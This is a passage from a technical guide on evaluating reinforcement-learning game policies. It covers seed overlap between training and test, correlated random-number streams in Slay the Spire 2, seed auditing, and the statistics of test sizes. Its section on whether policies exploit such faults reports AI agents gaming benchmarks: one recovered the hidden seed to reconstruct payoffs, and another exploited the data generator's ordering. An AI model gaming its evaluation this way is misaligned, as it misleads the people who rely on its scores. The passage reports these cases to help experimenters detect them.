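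In the experiment, learners rewarded only for the final result won 57% of their test games, while those that also received extra rewards with the sign reversed won 3%. Both groups played on the same schedule, so the reused seeds are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

### Workers, resets and level sequences

#### Parallel workers

Training programs often run many copies of a game in parallel, called workers, and commonly seed each one by adding its number, or rank, to a base seed. With a base seed of 0, 64 workers start from seeds 0 to 63. Researchers also repeat the training several times and tend to number the runs 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the run number is also the base seed, five runs use only 68 different seeds instead of 320. A test with base seed 5 then uses seeds 5 to 68, and the last training run already used 63 of them, even though no run was numbered 5.

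The maintainers of NumPy, Python's standard numerical library, warn against "unsafe strategies" that combine the base seed and the worker's number into a single integer. EnvPool, a library for running many games at once, accepts a list of seeds, one per game. But its default seed is 42, so if no seed is specified for either the training games or the test games, both start from 42.

#### Resets

A Gymnasium reset without a seed continues the same random sequence, so a run of 100,000 games may have only one seed in its records. If the test also starts from that seed, it begins by repeating the first training games, provided that the games draw their random numbers in the same order. A training run that stops and restarts from its original seed likewise repeats its early games. If the same seed is passed at every reset, a test of 1,000 games repeats a single game 1,000 times.

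A test seed can also start the generator partway through a training sequence. In the four-card example, seed 8 produces the stream 24, 10, 30, 28, 22, 4, 12, 5, 15. The first training deck uses the first three numbers, and the next deck, after a reset without a seed, uses 28, 22 and 4. A test with seed 30 starts with 28, 22 and 4, so it replays the training series from the second deck onwards. This happens easily here because the generator has only 30 possible states. Such an overlap is extremely unlikely to occur by accident with a well-seeded generator that has 128 bits of state, so in practice a repeated seed is the greater danger.

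#### Procgen's sequential levels

A program can't choose a new seed when it resets a Procgen game. In the competition forum, Leckofunny described the workaround of closing the game and recreating it with the desired seed as the lowest level and the number of levels set to 1. This normally restricts the game to that level.

Procgen also has an option for sequential levels. According to PyPI's *Procgen Benchmark*, finishing a level with this option on doesn't end the episode. The game continues with a new level, whose seed it derives from the current one, so the player can go through a series of levels even when the number of levels is set to 1. An experimenter who trains on "200 levels" with the option on may therefore be training on many more, some of which may be in the test range.

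A policy must finish one level to reach the next, so a weak policy may never leave the chosen seed range, while a strong one may go far beyond it. The documentation doesn't explain how the next seed is derived, so the settings alone don't show which levels a training run will reach. The option is off by default, and leaving it off avoids the problem.

The length of a chain can depend on the policy in blackjack too. In the six-deck illustration, a policy that takes one more card per hand gets through about 41 shoes in a night instead of 35. A learner tries many policies during training, so replaying the training night with the final policy may miss some of the seeds used in training.

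#### Reused keys in JAX

JAX, a numerical library from Google, handles random numbers differently. Its random functions have no hidden state. The program passes each function a key, which works like a seed, and the same key always gives the same numbers. To get new numbers, the program splits the key into new keys and uses those. A programmer who reuses the old key normally gets the old game again, with no error message.

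Splitting a key is also deterministic. If a training script and a test script both start from key 0 and split it the same way, they produce the same games. This is easy to overlook because each script seems to create a new key for every game.

### Deriving seeds that stay apart

#### SeedSequence

NumPy's SeedSequence derives many random streams from one root seed. It hashes the input integers and uses the result to set the generator's starting state. Small or similar seeds therefore lead to unrelated starting states, whereas copying such seeds directly into the generator could leave most of its state at zero. The spawn function creates as many child seeds as needed. According to NumPy's *Parallel random number generation*, the resulting streams are independent "with very high probability".

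A program can also pass SeedSequence a list of integers, such as the worker's number followed by the root seed. The two numbers stay separate, so worker 1 with root 0 doesn't get the same seed as worker 0 with root 1, which would happen if the program added them. To separate training from testing, an experimenter can put another number at the front of the list, for instance 0 for training, 1 for validation and 2 for testing.

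The order of the list matters slightly. In *SeedSequence.spawn()*, a message to NumPy's mailing list, Kern (2021) recommends putting the job-specific numbers before the program's main seed. The spawn function appends its own integers to the list, so with the main seed first, there is a tiny chance that a long series of spawned seeds will match one of the lists built by hand.

#### Hashing names and counters

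The same idea works in any programming language. For each shuffle, the program takes a short text that identifies it, such as "study 12, test, night 17, shoe 5", hashes it with SHA-256 and uses the first 64 bits as the seed. The seed depends on the shoe's position and not on the previous seed, so if two shoes get the same seed by chance, the shoes after them are unaffected.

Such a coincidence is very unlikely among 350,000 shoes with 64-bit seeds. But some games accept only 32-bit seeds, and then about 14 pairs of shoes would match. In that case the program should check for repeats and draw replacements. It can also prevent any overlap between training and test seeds by fixing one bit differently in each set, for example by making training seeds even and test seeds odd.

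The hashed text should include a main seed for the study. Kern advises against hashing a job's name alone, because a user who chooses a new main seed should get new results. For a test set, changing that one number produces a completely new set of games with the same names.

rlevo, a small library for reinforcement learning, follows a similar scheme. It derives a separate 64-bit seed for each combination of environment and trial, and from that seed it derives one seed for the game and another for the learner. Its developers also tell programmers not to draw from one random number generator shared by the whole program. When several workers share a generator, the numbers each one gets depend on which worker asks first, so the same starting seed can produce different games from one run to the next.

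#### Widely spaced blocks

Experimenters can also give each night or run its own block of seeds. In the blackjack illustration, starting test night n from seed 1,000 × n would leave room for 1,000 shoes per night, when each night needs only 35. The seeds for all 10,000 nights would fit within 32 bits.

Luan and colleagues used blocks in a later Connect Four evaluation. For training run s, opponent k and game j, the game's seed was

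1,000,000 × s + 700,000 + 10,000 × k + j

This formula leaves room for 10,000 games against each of 30 opponents before it reaches the next run's block. The evaluation needed only ten games against each of two opponents. But the seeds have 14 digits, so every part of the program has to handle numbers longer than 32 bits without truncating them.

Starting runs in separate blocks of seeds prevents overlap only when the simulator moves through seeds in known steps. If it scrambles each seed to produce the next, two runs can reach the same seed no matter how far apart they start. An experimenter who doesn't know how a simulator derives its seeds therefore can't rely on spacing.

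With some generators, adding the worker's number can be safe. Philox produces random numbers by encrypting a counter, and its seed sets the encryption key. The example in NumPy's guide uses Philox with a seed equal to a random 128-bit root plus the worker's number. Two random roots of that size are almost never close together, unlike hand-picked base seeds such as 0 and 1. The program must still use each worker number only once per root.

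All these methods prevent repeated streams, but different streams can still be related. Some generators can have correlations between streams that are hard to detect, according to *Parallel Random Number Generation*, the guide to randomgen, another Python library of random number generators.

### Logging every seed

The most direct check is to log each seed as the program uses it. In most simulators, a few functions set or reset the random number generator. The experimenter adds a line to each function to write the seed to a log file, along with the set (training, validation or test), the run, the episode and the position within the episode. Any function without this line leaves a gap in the log, so the experimenter needs to search the code for every place that creates a generator.

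A reset that continues the existing random number stream has no new seed to record, so the program can instead save a hash of the generator's internal state at the start of each episode. Also hashing the shuffled shoe or the finished level catches different seeds that produce the same game. In Procgen, where the game itself selects the next level, an experimenter who builds the package from source can make it report the current level's seed to the training program.

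Once the runs finish, a short script collects the seeds from each set and looks for any that appear in more than one. It should also count the distinct seeds within the test set. For the blackjack illustration, the results would be:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Test nights with the training night's starting seed | 0 |
| Test nights with a training seed at the same position | 0 |
| Training seeds that appear anywhere in the test | 34 |
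| Distinct seeds in the test | 10,034 of 350,000 |

The first two checks pass, and only the last two reveal the problems. The whole test log is less than 3 megabytes with 64-bit seeds, and comparing the sets takes about a second.

A deliberate overlap is a useful test of the audit itself. The experimenter starts one extra test night from the training night's sixth seed and runs the script again. The script should report about 30 shared shoes for that night. If it doesn't, some part of the program is not writing to the log.

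The log has to come from the real training run, because a later reconstruction may not match it. In another of their experiments, Luan and colleagues computed the test seeds partly from Python's built-in hash of each opponent's name. They hadn't saved the setting that keeps this hash the same between runs, so rerunning the command would not reproduce the same games, and the saved game records are the only evidence of what happened.

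If the audit finds an overlap, retesting the policy on new seeds is usually enough, and it doesn't need retraining. The exception is when someone has already used the flawed scores to choose among policies. Testing the chosen policy on unused seeds still gives a valid score for it, but they may have rejected a better policy.

The audit should also cover seeds and positions from earlier versions of the study. Luan and colleagues had a language model judge which of two moves was better in selected Leduc positions, and a revised version got 20 of 24 test positions right. All 24 had been in the previous development set, though none was in the current one, and errors on that earlier set had guided the revision. They therefore stopped counting the result as an independent test. When they later redesigned the judge for Goofspiel, a bidding game, they removed the 120 positions they had already used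 from a pool of 2,948 and drew new ones from the rest.

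## Random number streams that predict each other on every seed

Some random number generators link one random event to another in the same way on every seed. A policy can learn such a link in its training games and use it in the test games, even when the two sets share no seeds. Its in-sample and out-of-sample scores then both rise, so the generalisation gap stays small, and no choice of test seeds will reveal that part of the score comes from the generator.

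The best-documented examples come from Slay the Spire and its sequel, card games in which the player builds a deck while moving through a series of fights, events and treasure rooms. A seed determines each run. Both games use separate random number streams for different kinds of random event, so that an extra shuffle during a fight, for instance, doesn't change the cards offered after it, but the streams turned out to be related.

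### Twelve generators with the same seed

*Correlated Randomness in Slay the Spire*, written in July 2020 by a player using the name Forgotten Arbiter, describes the fault in the original game. At the start of a run, the program created twelve random number generators for monsters, mystery rooms, potions, card rewards and other elements. It gave them all the same seed, so they produced the same sequence of numbers.

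The first fight and the first mystery room each depend on the first number from their own stream, a fraction between 0 and 1. In the fight, a fraction below 0.25 gives a monster called the Cultist, and each of the other three quarters of the range gives a different group of monsters. In the mystery room, a fraction below 0.15 gives a fight, a shop or a treasure, and anything higher gives an event. The two fractions are equal, so if the first fight isn't against the Cultist, the fraction is at least 0.25 and the first mystery room is certain to be an event, instead of having the 85% chance set by the rules.

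Predictions about later rooms were less certain but still useful. If the first mystery room was an event, the rules give a 70% chance of another event in the second, which requires a fraction above 0.3. Suppose the first fight was against slimes and the second against the Cultist. The game doesn't repeat a fight among the first three, so it draws again if it gets slimes a second time. The Cultist can therefore come up in two ways:

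- The second fraction was below 0.25, which has a probability of 1/4 and rules out an event.
- The second fraction was in the slimes' quarter, above 0.75, and the game drew again and got the Cultist. This has a probability of 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12 and makes the second mystery room an event.

The chance of an event is therefore 1/12 ÷ (1/4 + 1/12) = 25%, not 70%.

Card rarity helped to predict potion drops, but neither helped to predict the mystery rooms. For potions and card rarity, the game draws a whole number from 0 to 99, which it calculates from the generator's output by a different method. A potion drops after the first fight if the number is below 40, and the first card on offer is uncommon if the number is below 35. An uncommon first card therefore guaranteed a potion, unless the player had received certain bonuses at the start.

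### How a fixed offset left the streams related

Slay the Spire 2 gives each stream a different seed. The program hashes the stream's name to get a fixed number and adds it to the seed of the run. However, the game used System.Random, the standard generator in the programming language C#, and this generator gives related numbers for related seeds. The player tckmn (2026), in *Correlated randomness in Slay the Spire 2*, traced the fault to the way System.Random sets itself up, which anyone can follow in the source code published by Microsoft:

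1. The generator takes the absolute value of the seed, S, and subtracts it from 161,803,398. The result is the last of 55 numbers in a table.
2. It fills the rest of the table with 1 and with differences between earlier entries.
3. It goes through the whole table four times, subtracting one entry from another.
4. To produce a random number, it subtracts one entry from another again.

All of this is arithmetic modulo M = 2<sup>31</sup> − 1, or 2,147,483,647: when a result is negative, the program adds M. The table starts with a constant minus S and the number 1, and subtracting one expression of the form a·S + b from another gives a third of the same form:

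(a₁·S + b₁) − (a₂·S + b₂) = (a₁ − a₂)·S + (b₁ − b₂)

So the first random number is x·S + y modulo M, where x and y are the same for every seed. A second stream whose seed is larger by d starts with

x·(S + d) + y = (x·S + y) + x·d

The first numbers from the two streams therefore always differ by x·d modulo M, whatever the seed of the run. The same holds for each later pair of numbers, with a different x for each position. For the first number, x is 1,121,899,819. Seed 0 gives 1,559,595,546 as its first number. Adding x and subtracting M gives 534,011,718, the first number from seed 1.

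Because of the absolute value, if the run's seed is negative and the offset makes it positive, S gets larger for one stream as it gets smaller for the other. The sum of the two first numbers is then fixed instead of the difference, so each number still determines the other.

#### An example with a modulus of 31

Suppose the first number from a generator with seed S is 3·S + 7 modulo 31. A game uses seed S to choose a region and seed S + 5 to decide whether the first fight drops a potion. The region is a forest if its number is below 16 and a cave otherwise, and a potion drops if its number is below 12. The potion number is always 3 × 5 = 15 more than the region number, modulo 31.

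| Seed of the run | Region number | Region | Potion number | Potion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | forest | 22 | no |
| 1 | 10 | forest | 25 | no |
| 2 | 13 | forest | 28 | no |
| 3 | 16 | cave | 0 | yes |
| 4 | 19 | cave | 3 | yes |
| 5 | 22 | cave | 6 | yes |
| 6 | 25 | cave | 9 | yes |
| 7 | 28 | cave | 12 | no |

Across all 31 seeds, a potion never drops in the forest but drops in 12 of the 15 caves. Under the rules, the chance should be 12 in 31 (39%) in both regions.

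Suppose the player has to guess whether a potion will drop. A policy trained on seeds 0 to 14 can learn to answer "no" in the forest and "yes" in the cave, which is right on 14 of the 15 seeds. On the unseen seeds 15 to 30, it is right on 14 of 16. If the draws were independent, no policy could do better in the long run than always answering "no", which is right 61% of the time.

### The effects in Slay the Spire 2

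In June 2026, tckmn measured the effects in test version 0.107.0 by sampling random runs. A single-player run starts in one of two regions, the Underdocks or the Overgrowth. The first fight dropped a potion 76% of the time in the Underdocks and 4% of the time in the Overgrowth. These figures assume that the player's starting bonus includes no cards or relics (items with lasting effects), because generating those uses the first number in the rewards stream.

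The Trash Heap event gives the player one of ten cards, but it never gave Rebound in single-player games. The event occurs only in the Underdocks, and the region numbers that lead there never occur together with the event numbers that give Rebound. In multiplayer games, the offset also depends on the player's Steam account number, so the links between streams differ by player.

One of the starting bonuses, Neow's Bones, comes with a random curse, which is a harmful card. The game picks one of ten curses, and each should have a 10% chance.

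| Curse | Intended | Underdocks | Overgrowth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 10% | 54% | 0% |
| Decay | 10% | 40% | 0% |
| Writhe | 10% | 4% | 74% |
| Shame | 10% | 0% | 19% |
| Injury | 10% | 0% | 6% |
| The other five together | 50% | 2% | 2% |

The game offers the bonus only when another stream's first number falls in a certain range, which narrows the possible curses further. An event that never appears in a sample may still be possible. One reader calculated the exact odds and found that Decay can occur in the Overgrowth, on one of the 257,539,712 seeds that offer Neow's Bones there.

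The links continued into later parts of the game. The second number in the rewards stream sets the amount of gold from the first fight, so that amount helped predict the second number in other streams. For example, when the first fight paid 14 gold, one of the four possible relics in a much later reward slot came up 84% of the time.

Players had complained that they got Debt too often, and tckmn had dismissed this as confirmation bias. tckmn later discovered the link between the streams by accident, while searching for seeds that produced a particular combination of cards. Many seeds matched, but none did once tckmn also required the run to start in the Overgrowth. On the matching seeds, the number that chose the region was always close to 0.1. A scatterplot of the region numbers against the card numbers then showed the pattern.

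Mega Crit fixed the fault in version 0.107.1, which reached all players on 18 June 2026, according to Kotaku. Its *Major Update #2* says the game now uses xoshiro256**, one of the generators described in *Scrambled Linear Pseudorandom Number Generators* (2018). Mega Crit plotted the region number against the curse number for 10,000 seeds. The points formed a clear pattern with the old generator and were spread evenly across the square with the new one. A given seed now produces a different run than it did before the update.

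A policy trained on version 0.107.0 could have learned to choose badly without learning to predict any particular event. Neow's Bones was worse than its designers intended because it came with Debt so often. Another bonus, the Large Capsule, was better than intended because its first relic was never a common one. A policy that learned the value of these bonuses from experience would misjudge them in the corrected game, even though its scores on training and test seeds from the old version would agree.

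### One reshuffle seed for every game

A programmer can create a simpler version of this fault by writing a fixed seed into the code, often for debugging, and forgetting to remove it. Suppose the four-card guessing game has two rounds. The game's seed determines the first deck, but the program always sorts the cards before the second round and reshuffles them with seed 8. The second deck is then ace, queen, king, jack in every game.

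A policy could play the first round without the memorised list, averaging 2.08 points, and use the list in the second to score 4. It would average 6.08 points on both training and test seeds, compared with 4.17 for a policy that plays both rounds without the list. If the program drew a new seed for each reshuffle, using the list would average only 1 point in the second round, and the policy's average total would fall to 3.08.

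If the program doesn't sort the cards before it shuffles them, the second deck varies from game to game. But seed 8 always swaps the middle two cards of the pile and leaves the others in place, so a policy can still predict every card, but only if it remembers the order of the discards.

A log of every seed, including derived ones, will reveal this fault because seed 8 will appear in both the training and test sets, but it won't reveal the fault in Slay the Spire 2, where the streams can all have different seeds and still be related.

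*EdgeBench* (2026), a set of long tasks for AI agents, had a similar problem with a constant seed in its scoring. In one task, agents developed controllers for a simulated two-legged walker, and the program that scored the controllers during development always used the same episode. One controller scored 301.5 on that episode but averaged about 12 over 100 episodes in a separate evaluation. Fresh seeds exposed this overfitting because they changed the whole course. But changing the test seeds does not change a constant reshuffle seed inside the game, so every new game still contains the same reshuffle.

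### Predictions the rules allow

Players can often predict random events by fair means. For example, the honest guesser in the four-card game counts cards, which would work just as well if a person shuffled the deck by hand.

The mystery rooms in the original Slay the Spire also allow fair predictions. The chance of a fight starts at 10%, rises by 10 percentage points after each mystery room that holds something else, and returns to 10% after a fight. The chance of a shop rises in the same way by 3 points, and the chance of a treasure by 2. A policy that remembers earlier rooms can therefore estimate what the next one will hold, which is part of playing well.

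An experimenter can tell the two kinds of prediction apart by asking whether a prediction would still work if the program drew truly random numbers and the rules stayed the same. Card counting and predictions based on the rising chances would still work, but predicting potions from the region would not.

Whether an artefact matters depends on what the test is for. If a policy will run only on version 0.107.0 of Slay the Spire 2, a score that includes the linked streams is an accurate forecast of how it will do, but it overstates how well the policy plays the game by its intended rules.

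### Do trained policies exploit these faults?

There appears to be no published example of a trained game policy that exploits linked streams or predicts a game's random number generator. Human players do something similar in Pokémon Red on the Game Boy, where the random numbers depend partly on the player's button presses, so repeating the same inputs gives the same results. Players trying to finish the game as fast as possible use this to control which creatures they meet. *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that a trained policy could do the same and proposes a series of random button presses after each reset to prevent it.

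The closest documented cases involve programs written by AI agents. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,385 records of agents working on benchmark tasks. In one task, an agent had to write a program that chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and learns which is best. The agent could find out the seed that generated the payoffs, and its program used the seed to reconstruct them and pick the best option every time. That program scored 1.0, while a program that didn't use the seed scored about 0.4.

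Another of their cases is closer to the fault in Slay the Spire 2 because the shortcut didn't require knowing any seed. The task was to work out from data which variables cause which. The program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. An agent's code assumed this order, and its score rose from 0.018 to 0.639. New seeds would have produced new data in the same order, so they wouldn't have exposed the shortcut. Shao and colleagues judged regularities in the generator to be the hardest type of shortcut to detect, since code that uses them can look like a reasonable solution.

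#### Neural networks that predict generators

Researchers can train neural networks to predict some random number generators. Hassan (2021), in *Cracking Random Number Generators using Machine Learning*, trained a network to reproduce xorshift128, a simple generator in which each number depends on the previous four, and then applied the idea to the widely used Mersenne Twister.

Since 2025, several studies have used transformers, the type of network behind language models. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained them on linear congruential generators, which multiply the last number by a, add c and take the remainder after dividing by m. The small generator behind the four-card deck is one of these, with a = 3, c = 0 and m = 31. The transformers learned to predict sequences whose values of a and c were not in the training data. They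 did so for m up to 2<sup>32</sup> when m was the same in training and testing, and up to 2<sup>16</sup> when m was also new.

The networks partly exploit a known weakness of these generators. When m is a power of two, the last binary digit of the numbers repeats every two steps, the last two digits every four steps and the last three every eight. A network can copy the last three digits from eight steps earlier and compute the others from the simpler pattern that remains. Its accuracy therefore jumps when the sequence length reaches 2, 4, 8 and so on.

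In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained transformers to predict permuted congruential generators, which scramble the digits before output to hide such patterns. The transformers succeeded for moduli m up to 2<sup>22</sup>. To reach 90% accuracy, they needed about ½√m numbers from the sequence as input, or 1,024 for the largest m. NumPy's default generator is of this type, with m = 2<sup>128</sup>. If the same relationship held at that size, a network would need about nine billion billion numbers.

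For the Mersenne Twister, *Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis* (2026) found that a neural network had only learned the generator's known formula, in which each new number depends on three of the previous 624, and was no faster than that formula. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) covers attempts to predict the Mersenne Twister with transformers, using numbers cut down to 8 to 16 bits.

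These experiments are weak evidence about game policies. Most of the networks received long runs of the generator's output and learned from the correct next number at every step. A game policy receives only results such as "potion" or "no potion" and learns from the score, so it is unlikely to learn to predict a good generator with a large state.

Linked streams are much easier to exploit. In Slay the Spire 2, a policy only had to learn that potions were common in one region and rare in the other, and reinforcement learning routinely picks up patterns like this. The lack of documented cases may only mean that few researchers have looked for them.

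### Replacing the generator

To find out whether a policy depends on a flaw in the generator, an experimenter can replace the generator, leave the rules and the policy unchanged, and run the test again. In the example with the forest and the cave, independent draws would give these long-run results:

| Policy | Flawed generator | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| "No" in the forest, "yes" in the cave | 90% | 50% |
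| Always "no" | 61% | 61% |

The trained policy loses its whole advantage and ends up worse than a constant answer.

A simple comparison policy is useful because a new generator can change how hard the game is. In Slay the Spire 2, the fix gave players more potions in the Overgrowth and fewer in the Underdocks, whether or not they knew about the links. If a scripted policy that ignores the links loses as many points as the trained policy, the game has probably become harder. If only the trained policy's score falls, that policy was probably relying on the links. The experimenter can also train a new policy with the new generator to see what score is possible without them.

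The new generator should have a different design from the old one, or it may have the same weakness. Its streams also need properly derived seeds, and any hard-coded seeds must be removed. A constant reshuffle seed produces a different deck with a new generator, so the old policy's score falls, but the next policy can memorise the new deck just as easily.

The two versions of the simulator produce different games from the same seeds, so the experimenter has to compare average scores over many games rather than game by game. An unchanged average shows that this policy doesn't depend on the flaw, though another policy trained on the old simulator still might.

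### Checking the simulator itself

An experimenter can check for linked streams before training. The program starts 10,000 runs with different seeds and records the first number from each stream as a fraction between 0 and 1. For each pair of streams (66 pairs if there are twelve streams), it plots one set of fractions against the other. If the points form lines or bands instead of filling the square evenly, the streams are linked. The second and third numbers from each stream need the same check.

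The usual correlation coefficient can miss the problem. If one fraction always equals the other plus a fixed shift δ, going back to 0 after 1, the correlation coefficient is

r = 1 − 6δ(1 − δ)

The correlation is zero when the shift δ is about 0.21, although each fraction then determines the other completely. A safer test divides the square into a 10 × 10 grid and counts the points in each cell. Independent streams put about 100 of the 10,000 points in each cell, usually between 80 and 120. With a fixed shift of 0.21, all the points fall in 20 of the 100 cells.

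Testing each stream on its own won't reveal the link, so the experimenter has to compare two streams. In System.Random, for example, the first numbers from randomly chosen seeds are spread evenly even though the streams are linked.

The experimenter can also compare how often events happen with how often they should happen under the rules, even without the program's code. If the Trash Heap gave each of its ten cards with equal probability, the chance of seeing no Rebound in 100 visits would be about 1 in 38,000.

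Overall frequencies can look right even when the streams are linked. The two regions of Slay the Spire 2 are about equally common, so potion rates of 76% and 4% average to 40%, the rate the original game sets for first fights. The experimenter therefore has to calculate frequencies separately for each situation the player can observe.

Splitting the results by region can still miss a correlation. The first mystery room was a fight about 10% of the time in both regions. But in the Underdocks, the rate was 41% when the game offered the Silver Crucible bonus at the start, and 0% when it offered the Precarious Shears instead. With hundreds of such comparisons, a few will look unusual by chance, so the experimenter should repeat any suspicious one on a new set of seeds.

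## Running the test: number of seeds, pairing and selection

With separate seed lists and a sound simulator, an experimenter can measure how well a policy plays unseen games. The result can still be misleading, because a score from a small test may be far from the policy's true average by chance, and a policy picked for its high test score usually does worse on new seeds than that score suggests.

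### Setting up the run

Before the first test game, the experimenter freezes the policy by saving one copy of the network's weights and stopping anything else from changing during play, such as the running averages that rescale the inputs. The copy can be a single checkpoint (the weights from one moment in training) or an average of several. A hash of the file identifies the copy later.

The test program must also load the file correctly. In *AlphaDefect*, Chen, Yu and Komiyama (2026) trained a network for each of six characters in Slay the Spire 2. When they packaged one network for the released game, a fault set its learned information about cards and relics to zero. The faulty version still won 11 of 28 runs, and an outsider could not have told from that result that the file was broken. The corrected version won 117 of 151.

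The experimenter then decides whether the policy plays greedily, always taking the action with the highest probability, or samples each action at random according to the probabilities. The two methods can give different scores, so the test should use the one the policy will use in practice. One game per seed is enough for greedy play. If the policy samples its actions, it can be useful to replay each game with a new sampling seed (the seed for the policy's own random choices).

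A greedy policy can also get stuck in a loop. In AlphaDefect's later tests, the program ended the player's turn when the same position came up for the fourth time in a row with almost no change in the enemies' health. It also counted a fight as lost after 20 turns without progress. The test plan should include such rules, and they must apply to every policy in the comparison.

The program then plays each test seed and saves one line per game with the seed, the result, the length and any error. The test also needs a rule for games that crash. In *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested another Slay the Spire 2 policy, SpireZero, and left out games that the program aborted, at most one per test. Leaving out one game in 2,000 hardly affects the result. If crashes were common and happened mostly in long games, leaving them out would mostly remove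 games in which the policy had survived.

Individual results are worth keeping even when the report gives only an average. Chen and colleagues compared their policy with a program that could see the hidden cards, starting from 241 positions. They had kept only the total for 94 of these, because the individual results were on a rented computer they had since returned, so their position-by-position comparison covers only the other 147.

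### How many games a test needs

If every game is a win or a loss and uses a new seed, the standard error of the win rate is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the win rate and n the number of games. The measured rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one about 95% of the time. For a policy that wins 73% of its games, this gives the following margins:

| Games | 95% margin, in percentage points |
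|---|---|
| 100 | ±8.7 |
| 500 | ±3.9 |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 |
| 2,000 | ±1.9 |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many games. A test on 100 seeds is enough to distinguish a good policy from a poor one, but not to rank two policies three points apart.

The formula breaks down in small tests and near 0% or 100%. A policy that wins all of its ten games would get a margin of zero. The Wilson interval avoids this:

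(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For ten wins out of ten, it runs from 72% to 100%. For 73 wins out of 100, it runs from 63.6% to 80.7%.

When games end in a score, the standard error of the average score is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n. In the four-card guessing game, the honest guesser averages 2.08 points with a standard deviation of about 0.81, so 100 games are enough to estimate that average to within about 0.16 points, or two standard errors.

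Some seeds are much easier than others, but Goodman and colleagues prove that this doesn't widen the margin of error for a win rate, as long as each game uses a new random seed. Suppose a policy is certain to win on half of all seeds and certain to lose on the rest. Its next game on a random seed is a win with probability 0.5, so the variance is the same as if it had a 50% chance of winning on every seed.

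### When one seed decides the game

The proof no longer applies if the experimenter plays the same seeds repeatedly. Goodman and colleagues measured how much a single seed matters in tabletop games. For each game, they played 200 seeds 1,000 times each, with equally strong players, and compared the first player's win rate on the best and worst seeds.

| Game | Best seed minus worst seed, in percentage points |
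|---|---|
| Poker | 100 |
| Love Letter | 99 |
| Hearts | 65 |
| Dominion | 32 |
| Connect 4 | 8 |

The seed changes nothing in Connect 4 itself, and a spread of 8 points is about what luck alone produces among 200 samples of 1,000 games. In poker, the first player could not lose on some deals and could not win on others. The deal mattered more than it would in longer games because the poker games were very short, often a single hand.

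Suppose the deal fully decides the result and half the deals favour the policy. The measured win rate then has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points if the policy plays 1,000 games on 1,000 different deals, but 15.8 points if it plays the same number of games as 100 on each of ten deals.

Seeds matter more as players improve, because stronger players waste fewer of the advantages they are dealt. When Goodman and colleagues increased their players' thinking time from none to a quarter of a second per move, the effect of the seed grew in most games. An experimenter therefore learns less from replaying the same seeds as a policy gets better.

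Repeated monitoring during training has the same limit. One of the AlphaDefect networks averaged a 58.6% win rate over its last 24 routine tests, a total of 4,608 games. But these tests all used the same 192 seeds, and the final network won 63.1% of games on 1,000 new seeds.

### Maps, action sampling and training runs

A published score can depend on the choice of test environments, the policy's random actions, and the luck of the training run that produced the policy. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, October 2026), an audit, measured these separately using XLand-MiniGrid, a library of small grid worlds. The policy had 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball on a 7 × 7 map while seeing only a small patch of it. The audit compared an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next, with a smaller network that has no memory.

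Each type of network was trained 30 times on the same 64 maps. Another 32 maps were used for validation and 64 for testing, and a check of the layouts ruled out duplicates. The policies sampled their actions, and Reveron-Fonseca replayed every saved checkpoint three more times with new sampling seeds, changing only the policy's random choices.

The LSTM succeeded on 84.0% of the test maps and the memory-free network on 58.9%. The replays left these averages almost unchanged, but the scores of individual policies changed. Action sampling accounted for 16% of the variation in test scores between training runs for the LSTM and 37% for the memory-free network. The rest came from differences between the trained policies.

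A yes-or-no summary of the same runs was far less reliable. The study counted a task as "acquired" if two validation scores in a row reached a threshold of at least 75%. Replaying the checkpoints changed this yes-or-no result for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs, and action sampling accounted for 76% of the variation in the result. An experimenter would need 11 training runs of each network to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the two using test scores, but 93 using yes-or-no results.

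#### Why more games don't replace more training runs

The audit's estimates make it possible to compare test designs before running them. If an experimenter trains r policies and plays each one k times on each of m maps, the variance of the average score is

R/r + M/m + I/(r × m) + S/(r × m × k)

R stands for differences between training runs, M for differences in difficulty between maps, I for maps that suit some policies better than others, and S for action sampling. For the memory-free network, the estimates were R = 0.0032, M = 0.0911, I = 0.0184 and S = 0.1313. With one play per map, they give these standard errors for a claim about new maps:

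| Training runs | Test maps | Games in total | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 640 | 640 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 64 | 640 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 640 | 6,400 | 2.2 |

Testing ten policies on the same 64 maps takes as many games as testing one policy on 640 maps, and it gives a better estimate of the training method's performance. The standard error can't fall below 5.7 points (√0.0032) with a single training run, however many games the policy plays, or below 3.8 points with only 64 maps, however many policies the experimenter trains.

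Someone who only wants to know how well one finished policy plays can ignore R and just run more games on new seeds. More games aren't enough to support a claim about a training method. Chen and colleagues trained each character's network once and acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the method from the luck of that run. Even within one run, after the win rate had stopped improving, the win rates of different checkpoints had a standard deviation of 1.2 points on 1,000 seeds. That is nearly as large as the sampling error of 1.4 points, and the published intervals don't include it.

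More runs and games don't explain why two policies differ. Reveron-Fonseca then tested a memory-free network of the LSTM's size that also received the current step number. It succeeded on 91.7% of a new set of maps, against 95.0% for the LSTM. Most of the LSTM's 25-point lead came from knowing how much time was left, though it had looked like a benefit of remembering the map.

### Comparing two policies on the same seeds

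When two policies play the same seeds, the experimenter can compare them game by game. This is a paired comparison, and it removes much of the luck of the draw because both policies face the same easy and hard games. Suppose policies A and B each play 2,000 seeds:

| | B wins | B loses |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 1,310 | 150 |
| A loses | 110 | 430 |

A wins 73% of its games and B 71%. The 1,740 seeds on which they had the same result say nothing about which is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the other 260. If b is the number of seeds that only A won and c the number that only B won, then

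z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c) = (150 − 110) ÷ √260 ≈ 2.5

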